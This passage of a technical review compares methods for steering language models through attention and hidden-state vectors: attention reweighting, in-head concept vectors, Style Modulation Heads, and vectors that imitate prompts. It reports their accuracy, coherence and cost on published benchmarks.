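Steering helps most where the unsteered model does badly. The differences between SEKA, AdaSEKA and PRISM-Δ are small by comparison, except on pronouns in Gemma-3-4B. PRISM-Δ isn't always better than SEKA. Gemma-3-12B named the right occupation 93.0% of the time with SEKA and 92.2% with PRISM-Δ.

The learned subspaces matter more in some models than in others. When Li and colleagues replaced them with random ones but kept the same heads, Qwen3-4B still scored 95.0% on the new-fact task, against 99.0% with the learned subspaces and 45.0% without steering. On average, a random subspace just lengthens the key a little, so much of the gain in this model seems to come simply from lengthening the keys. Gemma-3-12B scored only 63.1% with random subspaces, against 98.9% with the learned ones.

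These tasks are good tests of whether emphasis works, but their answers are too short to show much about whether it adapts over a long text. Ge and colleagues limited answers to 32, 64 or 128 tokens, depending on the task. On two of the three tasks, the highlighted words also practically contain the answer.

Steering improves accuracy but makes the writing somewhat less coherent. Ge and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 rate the coherence of Qwen3-4B's answers on the occupation task from 1 to 5. The unsteered model scored 4.28, SEKA 3.15, PRISM-Δ with keys only 3.78, and PRISM-Δ with keys and values 4.05.

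Ge and colleagues take this as a reason to edit values when quality matters. But in all five combinations of model and task that they report, their other measure, the variety of word pairs and triples in the text, was slightly lower when they edited both keys and values than when they edited keys alone. Editing values alone barely reduced this variety, but it raised accuracy on the occupation task only from 79.8% to 82.4%.

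### Speed and memory

Methods that edit keys work with FlashAttention because the edit happens before the model computes attention weights. Li and colleagues timed Qwen3-8B on prompts that averaged 4,362 tokens. The unsteered model took 0.55 seconds per prompt, SEKA 0.58, AdaSEKA 0.82 and PASTA 1.58. In batches of ten prompts, peak memory was about 28 GB for both the unsteered model and SEKA, 43 GB for AdaSEKA and 51 GB for PASTA.

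Ge and colleagues used different hardware, so their times aren't directly comparable. They measured 1.18 seconds without steering, 1.19 for SEKA and 1.48 for PRISM-Δ, with another 0.02 seconds for editing values. In Venkateswaran and Contractor's tests, SpotLight increased the average time for an IFEval answer from 3.7 to 4.9 seconds in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 5.0 to 5.3 in IBM's Granite 3.1 8B.

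### What follows the context

With attention reweighting, each new token has its own query, so the model recomputes its attention to the highlighted words at every step, whereas a persona vector adds the same direction each time.

An instruction might ask the model to open with a greeting and end with a question. At the start of the reply, the word "greeting" might have a score of 2 and "question" a score of 0, which gives "greeting" about 7.4 times as much attention. Near the end, the scores might be reversed. A bias adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't change the ratio of attention between the two words, whatever its size. The emphasis on the whole instruction can therefore stay constant while the model draws on different parts of it. Key scaling also lets the focus move, but it exaggerates the differences, so a factor of 3 raises the ratio from 7.4 to about 400.

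This kind of adaptation is limited because the model draws on stored values for the instruction, which it computed when it read the prompt. As the reply grows, only the proportions in which a head mixes these values change.

Venkateswaran and Contractor's conversation test gives some evidence that emphasis keeps working as the context grows. They gave models five constraints at the start, then five requests one at a time. Accuracy fell over the conversation by an average of 18.2% without steering and 9.3% with SpotLight. Repeating the constraints in the prompt at every turn had a similar effect, cutting the unsteered models' drop from about 20% to about 5%. The constraints stayed the same throughout, so they didn't test whether a model can shift its focus when the user's wishes change.

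### What stays fixed

Although the model rereads the instruction at each step, most of the settings that control the emphasis don't change during a reply.

| Method | Fixed during a reply | Adjusts at each step |
|---|---|---|
| PASTA | Heads and scaling factor | Nothing beyond ordinary attention |
| SpotLight | Target share | Size of the bias |
| Key scaling, basic form | Layers and scaling factor | Change in score, through the query |
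| SEKA | Heads, subspaces and gains | Change in score, through the query |
| AdaSEKA | Heads, gain and the blend chosen for the prompt | Change in score, through the query |
| PRISM-Δ | Head weights, subspaces and gains | Change in score, through the query |

Kang and Kim complain that attention methods keep the same settings throughout generation. This is therefore true of PASTA but only partly true of SpotLight, which keeps a constant target but recalculates the bias for every token and head.

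Choosing a gain in advance is as hard for attention steering as it is for concept vectors. For Qwen3-8B, the best key gain for PRISM-Δ was 0.05 on pronouns, 0.40 on occupations and 2.70 on new facts, a 54-fold range. Ge and colleagues chose these values on separate validation examples for each task, and they list the need for this tuning as the method's main practical limitation.

A relevance subspace is less tied to one task than a concept vector, which has to be made separately for each trait. When Ge and colleagues swapped the projections for occupations and new facts, the scores of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B fell by 1.8 to 6.9 points but stayed above those of the unsteered models.

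### The wish must be in the prompt

All of these methods require the user to specify which tokens to emphasise, and in the benchmarks the researchers did this. IFEval mixes its constraints into the request, so Venkateswaran and Contractor had another language model rewrite the prompts to list the constraints separately, and Kang and Kim did the same.

Software can do part of the work of choosing the span. Ge and colleagues used search tools to pick it for the occupation task in Qwen3-4B. The best tool found 76% of the correct span, and accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 92.4% for the correct span and 79.8% without steering. With a weaker tool that found 58%, accuracy was 86.4%. In a separate test, replacing a fifth of the correct span with irrelevant words reduced accuracy to 89.8%. So the span doesn't have to be perfect, at least when the task is to find a fact in a short text.

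Highlighting the whole context doesn't solve the problem, because attention weights must sum to 1. Li and colleagues gave models 30 passages, one of which contained the answer to a question. Models tend to miss answers in the middle passages. Highlighting roughly the middle twenty improved recall there, but highlighting all 30 sometimes made it worse.

More basically, attention reweighting requires the prompt to ask for the desired behavior. Suppose a user describes a bad week and would be helped by a gentler tone, but nothing in the prompt asks for one. A persona vector for empathy could still make the reply gentler. Attention reweighting would have no instruction to amplify unless a developer added one to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message.

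Even when an instruction is written in the prompt, steering attention toward it may not make the model follow it. Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on ComplexBench, which combines tasks such as role-play and creative writing with several kinds of constraint. SpotLight helped most with constraints on structure, such as output formats and templates, and also helped with topic, style and sentiment. It did not help with constraints that asked the model to be helpful or supportive. They suggest that these qualities depend more on what the model can already do. If so, extra attention to the request won't produce them.

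## Does a concept vector placed inside attention follow the context?

Attention reweighting can make a reply gentler only if the prompt asks for gentleness. A vector added inside an attention head doesn't need that request because it supplies the trait itself, as a persona vector does. The model also recomputes attention for every new token. Whether this lets the vector's effect adapt to the text depends on which part of the head receives the vector.

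### A vector on head outputs

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used the best-known method of this kind to make LLaMA-7B more truthful. They paired each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, with true and false answers. For every attention head, they recorded the output at the last token of each answer and trained a linear classifier to tell true answers from false ones. Many of the classifiers did no better than chance, but the best was right 83.3% of the time. They then steered the 48 heads with the most accurate classifiers.

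Each steered head has its own difference-in-means vector, computed from its outputs on true and false answers. The method scales this vector to length 1, calls it θ, and changes the head's output o at every generated token:

o′ = o + ασθ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, so the same strength α works for heads with large or small outputs.

A matrix W then maps the output to the width of the residual stream. Because matrix multiplication is linear,

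W(o + ασθ) = Wo + ασWθ

The last term does not depend on the text. Li, Patel and colleagues point out that the terms from all the steered heads in a layer add up, so the method adds a single constant vector per layer, however many heads it steers. A developer can store that vector permanently in the model's bias terms, as Li, Patel and colleagues did in a published version of LLaMA-2-7B.

So although inference-time intervention acts on attention heads, its direct effect is the same as adding a fixed vector to the residual stream at several layers. The choice of heads only determines which vector is added. Later layers may respond to that vector differently in different texts, but this is true of any vector added to the residual stream.

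### A vector on values or queries

DISCO, a method from Torop and colleagues, adds difference-in-means vectors to an attention head's values, queries, or both. Adding a vector to the values again shifts the head's output by a constant.

Ordinary hidden-state steering also produces constants of this kind, because the added vector passes through the value and output matrices of every head in the next layer. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) examines these constants for refusal vectors in Gemma-2-2B and suggests that the same vector may represent refusal well in some heads but the opposite in others. If so, giving each head its own vector could help even when all the vectors are fixed.

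Query steering works differently. Since (q + λr) · kⱼ = q · kⱼ + λ r · kⱼ, adding a vector r to the query with strength λ shifts token j's score by λ r · kⱼ / √d. Softmax cancels any shift that all tokens share, so only the differences between tokens matter. For tokens i and j, the ratio of attention weights becomes

a′ᵢ / a′ⱼ = (aᵢ / aⱼ) · exp(λ r · (kᵢ − kⱼ) / √d)

For example, let r be (1, 0) and the query be (1, 1). The keys have two numbers, so d is 2, and setting λ to √2 makes each token's shift equal to the first number in its key. Here are two contexts with two tokens each:

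| Keys | Shifts | First token's weight before | First token's weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 2 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| (2, 0) and (2, 1) | 2 and 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the first context, attention moves strongly towards the first token. In the second, it doesn't move however large λ is, because the keys differ only in a direction perpendicular to r. Luo and colleagues prove that, in general, query steering leaves attention unchanged exactly when r is perpendicular to every difference between keys.

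The same fixed vector therefore has different effects in different contexts, but those effects are not chosen to suit the task. The vector r is averaged over prepared examples, while the keys come from the current text. In the earlier example, the extra attention may help if the first token belongs to an instruction, but it does harm if that token is a comma and the second is a price that the answer depends on. Luo and colleagues found that query steering often pulls attention away from tokens that the model needs.

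They also found that query steering relies heavily on differences between keys. Most of the effect on truthfulness disappeared when they removed from r the directions in which keys varied most, even when those directions accounted for only 20% of the total variance.

Hidden-state steering changes attention in a similar way, though less directly, because later layers compute their queries from the altered hidden states. The effect of a fixed vector can therefore vary with the keys in the context even when the vector is added outside attention.

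### What query steering can add

Steering a query changes only the proportions in which a head mixes values, so it cannot supply useful content that no token in the context has. Torop and colleagues report results consistent with this limit. Query steering did better than value steering in both of their models on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, but value steering did better when the models wrote their own answers. They suspect that the multiple-choice format suited query steering because the prompt contained both the true and the false answer, so attention could shift towards the true one.

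The same limit may explain why models tolerate much larger vectors on queries than on values. However strong the query vector is, a head's output remains a weighted average of values already in the context, whereas a stronger value vector can push the output further. For traits such as power-seeking, Torop and colleagues looked for the highest strength at which no more than 3% of answers were ungrammatical or incoherent. For truthfulness, they used the strength that gave the best score. In every case, the strength for queries was 3 to 8 times the strength for values.

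This difference matters when someone steers the input to attention, before the head computes queries, keys and values from it. Adding a vector z to that input shifts the queries by W_q z, the keys by W_k z and the values by W_v z, where each W is the matrix that produces that quantity. The key shift cancels in softmax, so steering the input is equivalent to steering the queries and values with one shared strength. The values then reach their limit while the queries could still be steered more strongly. DISCO sets the two strengths separately.

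These derivations leave out positional encoding. Many models, including Llama, encode position by rotating queries and keys. If the vector is added before the rotation, the shift in an attention score also depends on how far apart the query and key tokens are.

### Readable heads and steerable heads

DISCO chooses heads much as inference-time intervention does. Torop and colleagues test how well each head's vector separates new examples with the trait from those without it, and steer the heads where it does so best. More heads passed a given accuracy with queries or values than with head outputs.

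But a head whose output predicts whether a trait is present may have little influence on whether the model expresses it. In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) told models to answer math problems without explanation and recorded each head's output just before the answer began. Many heads' outputs predicted whether the answer would be correct. Yet steering the most predictive heads with inference-time intervention reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the MATH-500 test from 40.8% to 23.6%.

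COMPASS instead selects attention heads by their likely effect on the answer. It compares the opening tokens of correct and incorrect answers and estimates how much each head's vector would favour the openings typical of correct ones. It then steers the heads with the highest estimates by adding their vectors, which remain fixed. Correct answers often opened with "To", as in "To find the total", and the steered models tended to start that way and work through a short solution. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by an average of 16 percentage points across three models.

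*ChainSearch* (2026) reports a similar problem on an artificial reasoning task. Heads that separated the two classes of examples well had no consistent advantage over heads chosen at random.

Better ways of selecting attention heads can also help. In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network for each head to compress its output into a sequence of discrete codes, then scored the head by how well those codes distinguished truthful answers from untruthful ones. This method can pick up patterns that a linear classifier misses. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their top 48 heads overlapped very little with the 48 that inference-time intervention selected.

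The choice of heads made a large difference. Without steering, the Qwen model gave the correct answer the highest probability on 40.2% of TruthfulQA questions. Inference-time intervention lowered this to 24.5%, while REAL raised it to 44.4%, even though both methods used difference-in-means vectors.

REAL also steers higher-scoring heads more strongly, so not all of its advantage comes from choosing different heads. A test on Llama-2-7B-Chat separated the two effects. With 48 heads and the best strength for each method, inference-time intervention scored 35.2%. REAL scored 38.1% when it steered all its chosen heads at the same strength, and 42.8% when the strength varied with the head's score. Steering all 1,024 heads equally gave 17.8%, below the unsteered model's 28.5%.

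### Style Modulation Heads

Izawa and colleagues looked for where in the model a persona first forms. They computed persona vectors at the inputs and outputs of attention and the MLP in every layer, and compared their directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction in the residual stream changed sharply after attention in layer 20 and then stayed almost constant. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sharp change came at layer 14. When they steered the output of one attention or MLP block at a time, steering attention in these layers had by far the strongest effect.

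They then measured how much each head contributed to the persona vector there. Let fᵢ be the difference in means for head i's output, and Wᵢ the matrix that maps this output to the residual stream. The persona vector for the whole attention output is the sum over heads:

f = Σᵢ Wᵢfᵢ

A head's contribution score is the dot product of its term with the total, (Wᵢfᵢ) · f. In each model, the same three heads scored highly for all the personas. Izawa and colleagues call them Style Modulation Heads. But for hallucination in Qwen, they steered three different heads in layer 19, where steering had a stronger effect.

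The models also seem to use these heads when a prompt asks for a persona. When Izawa and colleagues set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero under such a prompt, the persona weakened sharply. Zeroing random heads did not have this effect.

They compared steering the three heads with steering at other sites, including the residual stream after attention and after the MLP. They ran 12 tests per model. In six, the prompt was neutral and the vector had to add a persona. In the other six, the prompt asked for the persona and the vector had to remove it.

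To score a site, they tried a range of strengths and drew a curve of the best trait score at each level of coherence. They then averaged the curve from a coherence of 80 out of 100 up to the highest level every site could reach. Steering the three heads gave the best score in 11 of the 12 tests for Qwen and 9 of the 12 for Llama.

The table gives some examples, using a more conservative version of the score. Higher is better in every column, including the last, where the aim was to remove the trait.

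| Where the vector goes | Add humour, Qwen | Add passion, Qwen | Add hallucination, Llama | Remove sycophancy, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after MLP | 10.7 | 90.0 | 27.3 | 42.2 |
| Residual stream after attention | 12.4 | 92.2 | 33.0 | 52.6 |
| Whole attention output | 13.3 | 91.6 | 24.9 | 58.2 |
| Three heads | 40.8 | 92.8 | 25.6 | 90.6 |

The advantage is large for humour and for removing sycophancy, but almost zero for passion, which steering at any site produced easily. The three exceptions in Llama all involved adding a harmful trait (evil, sycophancy or hallucination), and for those, steering the residual stream after attention worked best.

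None of this advantage comes from following the context, because both methods add a constant vector at the same point in the residual stream. Steering the whole attention output adds αf, while steering three heads adds α times only three of the terms that sum to f. Izawa and colleagues improved the trade-off by leaving most heads out of a fixed vector, so some of the incoherence of ordinary persona steering comes from a poorly chosen vector rather than from keeping the vector fixed.

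The comparison may somewhat understate how well steering the residual stream works, because it seems to use the layer chosen for attention (layer 14 in Llama) at every site. Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, had found layer 16 most effective for steering Llama's residual stream.

It is also unclear how well the method works in other models. In Gemma-3-12B and the larger Qwen3-30B, Izawa and colleagues found influential heads in several layers instead of one, and in Qwen3-30B the most effective layer varied with the trait.

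*LocUS* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) tested Style Modulation Heads on toxicity, sentiment and sycophancy in three models. In DeepSeek-7B, steering these heads cut toxicity by 93%, compared with 82% for adding vectors to the residual stream at every layer. In Llama-8B, the figures were 12% and 79%. Steering the heads was also less effective than steering the residual stream at making film reviews more negative in all three models, and it never reduced sycophancy by more than 6%.

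Part of the gap may come from the size of the intervention, since the residual-stream method steered every layer and the heads are all in one layer. Tallini and colleagues also argue that selecting heads doesn't solve another problem. If the examples with a trait differ from the others in some unrelated way, each head's difference in means includes that too. Their method, LocUS, therefore limits each head's vector to directions associated with words related to the trait.

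### Inside attention but still pre-computed

Vectors placed inside attention heads don't need many examples. Inference-time intervention can find useful directions from as few as 40 samples, and Izawa and colleagues used about 200 answers per persona. But someone still has to choose which trait the examples show.

A method can therefore act inside attention and still need pre-computed data, as in-head vectors do. SpotLight needs none, because it works from the instruction the user marks and steers every head. PASTA and SEKA, which also reweight attention, need examples, but not of the particular trait the user wants. PASTA uses them to choose which heads to steer, and SEKA uses them to learn what relevance looks like in a key.

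Vectors placed inside attention heads can vary with the prompt. The usual approach gives each head the same vector whatever the input, which *IDEEA* (2026) calls "input-independent steering". *IDEEA* instead proposes matching the input's activations to clusters of examples. The vector can then differ from one prompt to another, but the examples still limit what it can represent.

Kang and Kim question whether fixed vectors can adapt to the text. Their doubt applies most directly to vectors added to values and head outputs, because those vectors add the same thing at every step. A query vector's effect does change with the text, but not necessarily in a way that helps a user who wants a gentler reply.

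## How does a prompt's effect differ from that of a constant vector?

Unlike a constant vector, an instruction in the prompt, such as "be gentle", influences each token through attention, so its contribution can vary with context. Prompting is therefore an example of context-sensitive control inside a model.

For a single attention head, the difference is easy to write down. Let o be the head's output for some token when the prompt lacks the instruction. When the prompt includes it, let m be the share of attention the head gives to the instruction, and v̄ the attention-weighted average of the instruction's values. If nothing else changes, the new output is (1 − m) o + m v̄, so the instruction changes the output by

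m (v̄ − o)

All three quantities vary from token to token. A head might give the instruction 40% of its attention at the start of a sentence and 2% in the middle of a word, so the instruction would have far more effect at the start. If the instruction has several words, v̄ also shifts as the head attends to different words.

### Measuring what an instruction changes

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measure this effect on the whole hidden state. They let a model write a reply to a prompt that contains an instruction. They then run the same reply through the model twice, once after that prompt and once after the prompt without the instruction, and subtract:

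Δᵢ = hᵢ (with the instruction) − hᵢ (without it)

Here hᵢ is the hidden state of the reply's i-th token at some layer. The reply's words are the same in both runs, so the difference Δᵢ comes from the instruction. Adding Δᵢ to the hidden state from the run without the instruction gives exactly the hidden state from the run with it. In this sense, prompting is a form of hidden-state steering in which the model computes a new vector for every token.

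Δᵢ includes every change the instruction has made up to that layer. To measure how much each layer adds, Heyman and Vandeputte also calculate a local version, which keeps the changes from earlier layers but removes the instruction's influence within the layer itself.

The changes were very uneven from token to token. In one example, Llama-3.2-3B was instructed to be sycophantic and replied to a user who complained that traditional holidays had become too commercial. The instruction strongly changed the hidden states at some tokens of the reply and barely changed them at others. The strong changes mostly came at sentence markers and at branching points, where the reply could become more or less sycophantic. Other traits and models showed similar variation.

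The effect also varied between layers. Some layers added almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question, and these alternated with layers that changed many tokens. Chen and colleagues had already chosen which layer to steer with persona vectors for each trait and model. In eight of nine cases, they chose the last layer where the instruction had a strong local effect, or the layer after it.

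### When a prompt would amount to a constant vector

Prompting would reduce to adding a constant vector at one layer under two assumptions:

1. At every token, the change lies along a single direction z, so that Δᵢ = cᵢ z for some number cᵢ.
2. The change has the same size at every token.

Heyman and Vandeputte think a single direction is plausible for many traits, because earlier work on steering had found directions that control behaviour. But their measurements clearly contradict the assumption of equal size.

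They replace it with a weaker one, that the size of the change depends on the token's own hidden state before steering. This leads to a method they call Prompt Steering Replacement, or PSR:

h′ = h + α λ(h) z

λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

Training sets the direction z, the vector w and the number b, while the user can adjust the overall strength α. If b is −1, a token with w · h = 0.5 gets no push, and one with w · h = 3 gets a push of 2αz.

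The formula for λ resembles an attention score. If an instruction token's key is fixed, its score is the dot product of the current hidden state with a fixed vector, and w can be that vector. The resemblance is incomplete because attention weights also depend on the other tokens' scores.

To train a PSR for a persona, Heyman and Vandeputte used replies generated and filtered in the same way as for a persona vector, but only those written under instructions to show the trait. They then trained the PSR to bring the model's hidden states as close as possible to those the instruction produces. I will call this imitation training.

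Likelihood training instead maximizes the probability of the instructed replies, without using the hidden states. With either method, the steered model has to show the trait without seeing the instruction.

### Personas at equal coherence

Heyman and Vandeputte tested three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For each method, they found the strength that gave an average coherence of 80 out of 100, then compared trait scores. They also compared the methods at the coherence of prompted replies, which is a stricter test. Each cell in the table gives the trait score at a coherence of 80, followed by the score at the coherence of prompted replies.

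| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, constant, difference in means | 46.1 / 28.9 | 49.8 / 30.2 | 74.8 / 34.8 |
| One layer, constant, imitation training | 79.3 / 57.4 | 89.0 / 50.1 | 71.6 / 48.8 |
| One layer, token-specific strength, imitation training | 91.1 / 66.8 | 98.8 / 74.7 | 83.3 / 60.9 |
| All layers, constant, imitation training | 98.9 / 95.8 | 98.9 / 91.3 | 96.1 / 83.6 |
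| All layers, token-specific strength, imitation training | 98.6 / 92.5 | 99.2 / 96.4 | 96.8 / 83.9 |
| Instruction in the prompt | – / 91.5 | – / 95.7 | – / 71.6 |

The method that scores 91.1 in Llama-3.2-3B varies its strength, and it also gets its direction from training instead of from a difference in means. Either change could have contributed to the increase from 46.1, so the increase is weaker evidence against constant vectors than it appears.

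The results for steering only the reply's tokens show how much of the gain comes from better training and how much from varying the vector's strength. In Llama-3.2-3B, the difference-in-means vector scored 46.1, a constant vector from imitation training scored 78.1, and a version whose strength varied by token scored 91.8. Better training accounts for about 32 points of the gain and varying the strength for about 14. Llama-3.1-8B shows the same pattern, with scores of 49.8, 87.9 and 99.1. In Qwen2.5-7B the scores were 74.8, 73.5 and 87.2, so the whole gain came from varying the strength.

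Constant vectors did about as well as token-specific ones when applied at every layer. They reached 98.9 in Llama-3.2-3B, and at the same coherence as prompting, they beat it in two of the three models. Much of the weakness of ordinary persona vectors therefore comes from how researchers compute them and from steering only one layer. However, constant vectors seemed more prone to oversteering.

### How a constant push becomes uneven

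A constant vector can imitate an uneven effect because later layers respond to it differently at different tokens.

Heyman and Vandeputte measured how far each method's changes were from the prompt's, relative to the size of the prompt's changes. An error of 0 means the method imitates the prompt perfectly, and an error of 1 means it does no better than leaving the model unsteered. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, methods that steered one layer had errors above 1 at that layer, which is worse than no steering, but below 1 in later layers. A constant vector added at layer 16 had begun to produce a pattern of strong and weak changes like the prompt's by layer 26.

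Steering all layers worked much better. From layer 10 on, the token-specific version came closer to the prompted hidden states than a differently worded instruction for the same trait did. The constant version also had low errors.

Yet these two versions used quite different vectors at the same layers. Because training adjusts all the layers together, one layer's vector can compensate for another's. Several sets of directions can therefore produce nearly the same hidden states, which makes it hard to say what Kang and Kim's "ideal" direction at a given layer would be.

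### Formats and concepts are harder

Constant vectors did much worse on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions. Heyman and Vandeputte used a version with 12 types of format instruction, such as writing in lowercase or adding a title, and didn't show the instruction to the steered models. The table shows the percentage of replies that followed the instruction, averaged over instruction types, for methods with likelihood training.

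| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| One layer, constant | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| One layer, token-specific strength | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| All layers, constant | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| All layers, token-specific strength | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

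At one layer, a constant vector had almost no effect in three of the models, while adjusting its strength for each token raised accuracy to between 55% and 66%. A likely reason is that many formats depend on position. For example, a title belongs at the start of a reply, so steering towards one is useless everywhere else.

Constant vectors applied at all layers and trained by imitation scored 98.9 on personas but only 13% to 37% on IFEval. Part of this gap may arise because Heyman and Vandeputte fixed the steering strength α at 1 for IFEval instead of searching for the best value.

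The assumption that an instruction's effect lies along a single direction also seems to fail for several instruction types, since imitation training barely reduced the difference from the prompted hidden states. Likelihood training worked better for most of the token-specific models because it only has to produce the right text. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest combining a few directions in future versions.

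Some instructions also contain details that no single vector can supply, such as how many sections to write. With the five instruction types of this kind excluded, token-specific steering at all layers beat prompting in three of the four models. Steering also helped when the instruction was already in the prompt. Adding token-specific steering at one layer raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 85.7% to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence, but the other three models lost 2 to 6 points of coherence.

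AxBench tests whether a model can work a given concept into its answer while staying fluent and relevant, and combines these criteria into a score from 0 to 2. Heyman and Vandeputte used 500 concepts for each of two Gemma models. Difference-in-means vectors scored 0.18 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.32 in Gemma-2-9B. With imitation training and steering at all layers, constant vectors scored 0.78 and 1.05, and token-specific vectors scored 0.87 and 1.12. Prompting scored 0.73 and 1.08.

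Varying the strength therefore helped on AxBench, but less than changing how the vectors were made and where they acted. With imitation training at one layer of Gemma-2-9B, fixed and varying strengths both scored 0.90. The best method outperformed prompting because it expressed the concept more strongly, but in the smaller model its answers were noticeably less relevant to the question.

A PSR still needs separate training examples for each trait, and someone has to write a prompt that already produces the trait at least some of the time. In the conference summary of *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte say that the method handles single instructions, not full system prompts, so it can't yet replace prompting.

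### One steered token in place of a prompt token

PSR imitates the effect of attention by adjusting a vector's strength at each token. Another option is to steer a token once and let later tokens attend to its altered keys and values in the KV cache, as they would attend to a prompt. Zhu and Zhu asked when this could have the same effect on an attention head as adding a token to the prompt.

Let t be the last token of the original prompt and p the token that someone might add after it. Each has a value, vₜ or vₚ, and an unnormalised attention weight, aₜ or aₚ, which is the exponential of its score. For the steered token to do the work of both, it needs their combined weight and their weighted average value:

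a′ₜ = aₜ + aₚ

v′ₜ = (aₜ vₜ + aₚ vₚ) / (aₜ + aₚ)

Suppose token t has weight 1 and value 0, token p has weight 3 and value 4, and the other tokens together have weight 4 and value 0. With p in the prompt, the head's output is (3 × 4) / 8 = 1.5. Without p, steering t to weight 4 and value 3 gives the same output, (4 × 3) / 8 = 1.5.

Zhu and Zhu prove that one vector r, added to the hidden state of t, can meet both requirements. The proof needs a direction z that has no effect on the token's value but does change its attention score for the current query. Such directions should be common, because the value matrix compresses the hidden state heavily. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it turns 4,096 numbers into 128. The vector is

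r = aₚ / (aₜ + aₚ) · (hₚ − hₜ) + c z

The first term moves the hidden state part of the way from t to p, which produces the right value. The second term adjusts the weight without changing that value, and c is chosen to make the total weight correct.

Unlike an ordinary concept vector, which is fixed, this vector depends on the added token, the existing context and the query of the token attending to them. The theorem treats all the other hidden states as fixed and leaves out positional encoding and the rescaling that real models apply.

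### What happens when the query changes

Each later token has its own query, so a vector built for one may not suit the next. Zhu and Zhu show that the match still holds if the change in the query is perpendicular to two vectors: the difference between the keys of p and t, and the change that steering makes to the key of t. The first condition preserves the balance between p and t, and the second preserves the boost in the steered token's weight.

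If queries have 128 numbers, this leaves at least 126 dimensions in which they can change freely. But a change in the remaining one or two can have a large effect. In the example above, suppose the instruction is less relevant to a later token, so the weight of p falls from 3 to 1 while everything else stays the same. The prompted output drops to 4 / 6, or 0.67. The steered output remains 1.5 because the steered token combines the two values in fixed proportions.

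Outside the matching set, the error is at most proportional to the query's distance from that set, so it is small for queries close to the set. The error also can't exceed the largest distance between any two of the original values.

Longer prompts are harder to match because, with one steered token, each extra prompt token can add another direction in which the query must not change. A 30-token instruction could therefore restrict up to 31 of the 128 dimensions. Adding the same vector to more tokens doesn't solve the problem, since it can add restrictions too. Tests on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B supported this account: errors grew with distance from the matching set and tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens, even with positional encoding and rescaling included.

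All the heads in a layer also read the same hidden state, so one vector has to work for all of them. Zhu and Zhu construct a case with two heads in which a suitable vector exists for each head separately but none works for both. In other cases, the heads' errors cancel when the layer combines their outputs. A match at one layer does not guarantee a match through the whole model, because the steered token changes what later layers receive.

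### Why steered states still match no prompt

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a result that seems to support the opposite conclusion. Adding a steering vector at every token almost surely produces hidden states that no prompt can produce without steering.

A vocabulary is finite, so the possible prompts are countable, and each one leads to particular points in the space of hidden states. No prompt reaches the continuum of states between those points. A randomly chosen vector therefore has zero probability of moving one of the points exactly onto another.

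Real concept vectors come from the same model, so they aren't random. Mishra and colleagues therefore extend the proof to difference-in-means vectors, under mild conditions on the examples. They also consider a vector chosen to make the hidden state at one token match the one another prompt produces. The hidden states still almost surely differ at the next token.

The two results are compatible because they compare different things. Zhu and Zhu start from a prompt token and construct a vector that reproduces its effect on one head for one query. Mishra and colleagues add a steering vector at every token and ask whether any prompt reproduces the complete hidden state. A vector can match a prompt token's effect on one head for one query even if no prompt reproduces the complete hidden state that results from adding that vector at every token. The proof that a forced match fails at the next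 token is also consistent with Zhu and Zhu's finding that their match generally becomes inexact when the query changes.

Mishra and colleagues prove that exact matches have zero probability, but leave close matches to future work. Ruling out exact matches doesn't rule out close ones. If you add 0.001 to every whole number, none of the results is a whole number, but each is within 0.001 of a whole number. Heyman and Vandeputte trained vectors to imitate an instruction, and these vectors came closer to the instruction's hidden states than another wording of the instruction did.

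Ordinary vectors seem to push hidden states further from those a prompt can produce. Mishra and colleagues tested refusal and "evil" persona vectors in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. They used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its hidden states by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the prompts from unsteered states but failed at the first token for every steered one. When they picked the nearest token at each position anyway, they usually got the original prompt back, so the steered states were usually still closer to that prompt's states than to those of any alternative the search considered. The search covers only prompts of the original length, so it can't find one with an added instruction.

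They also put up to 64 examples of the target behaviour in the prompt. With 32 or more, Llama-3.2-1B often behaved as it did under steering, but its hidden states were further from the steered ones than with no examples. The same behaviour can therefore arise from different hidden states. The theorem only rules out identical hidden states, so the claim in one of their figure captions that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt" is too strong.

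### Steering only the start of a reply

Since one altered token can influence everything after it, Zhu and Zhu tested whether steering could stop early. Their method, Prefix Steering, adds an ordinary difference-in-means vector at the final prompt token and either stops there or continues for a few generated tokens. In their main tests, they compared steering for one or five tokens with steering throughout the reply.

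The experiments used Qwen3 with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion. One task called for refusing harmful requests, one for positive sentiment and one for politeness. In the other two, the model solved a mathematics problem and then had to give its final answer either in a box or as plain text. Loss of capability was measured with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for the first three tasks and by the accuracy of the mathematical answers for the other two. The tests were repeated with COAST, a method that rotates the hidden state towards the vector without changing its length.

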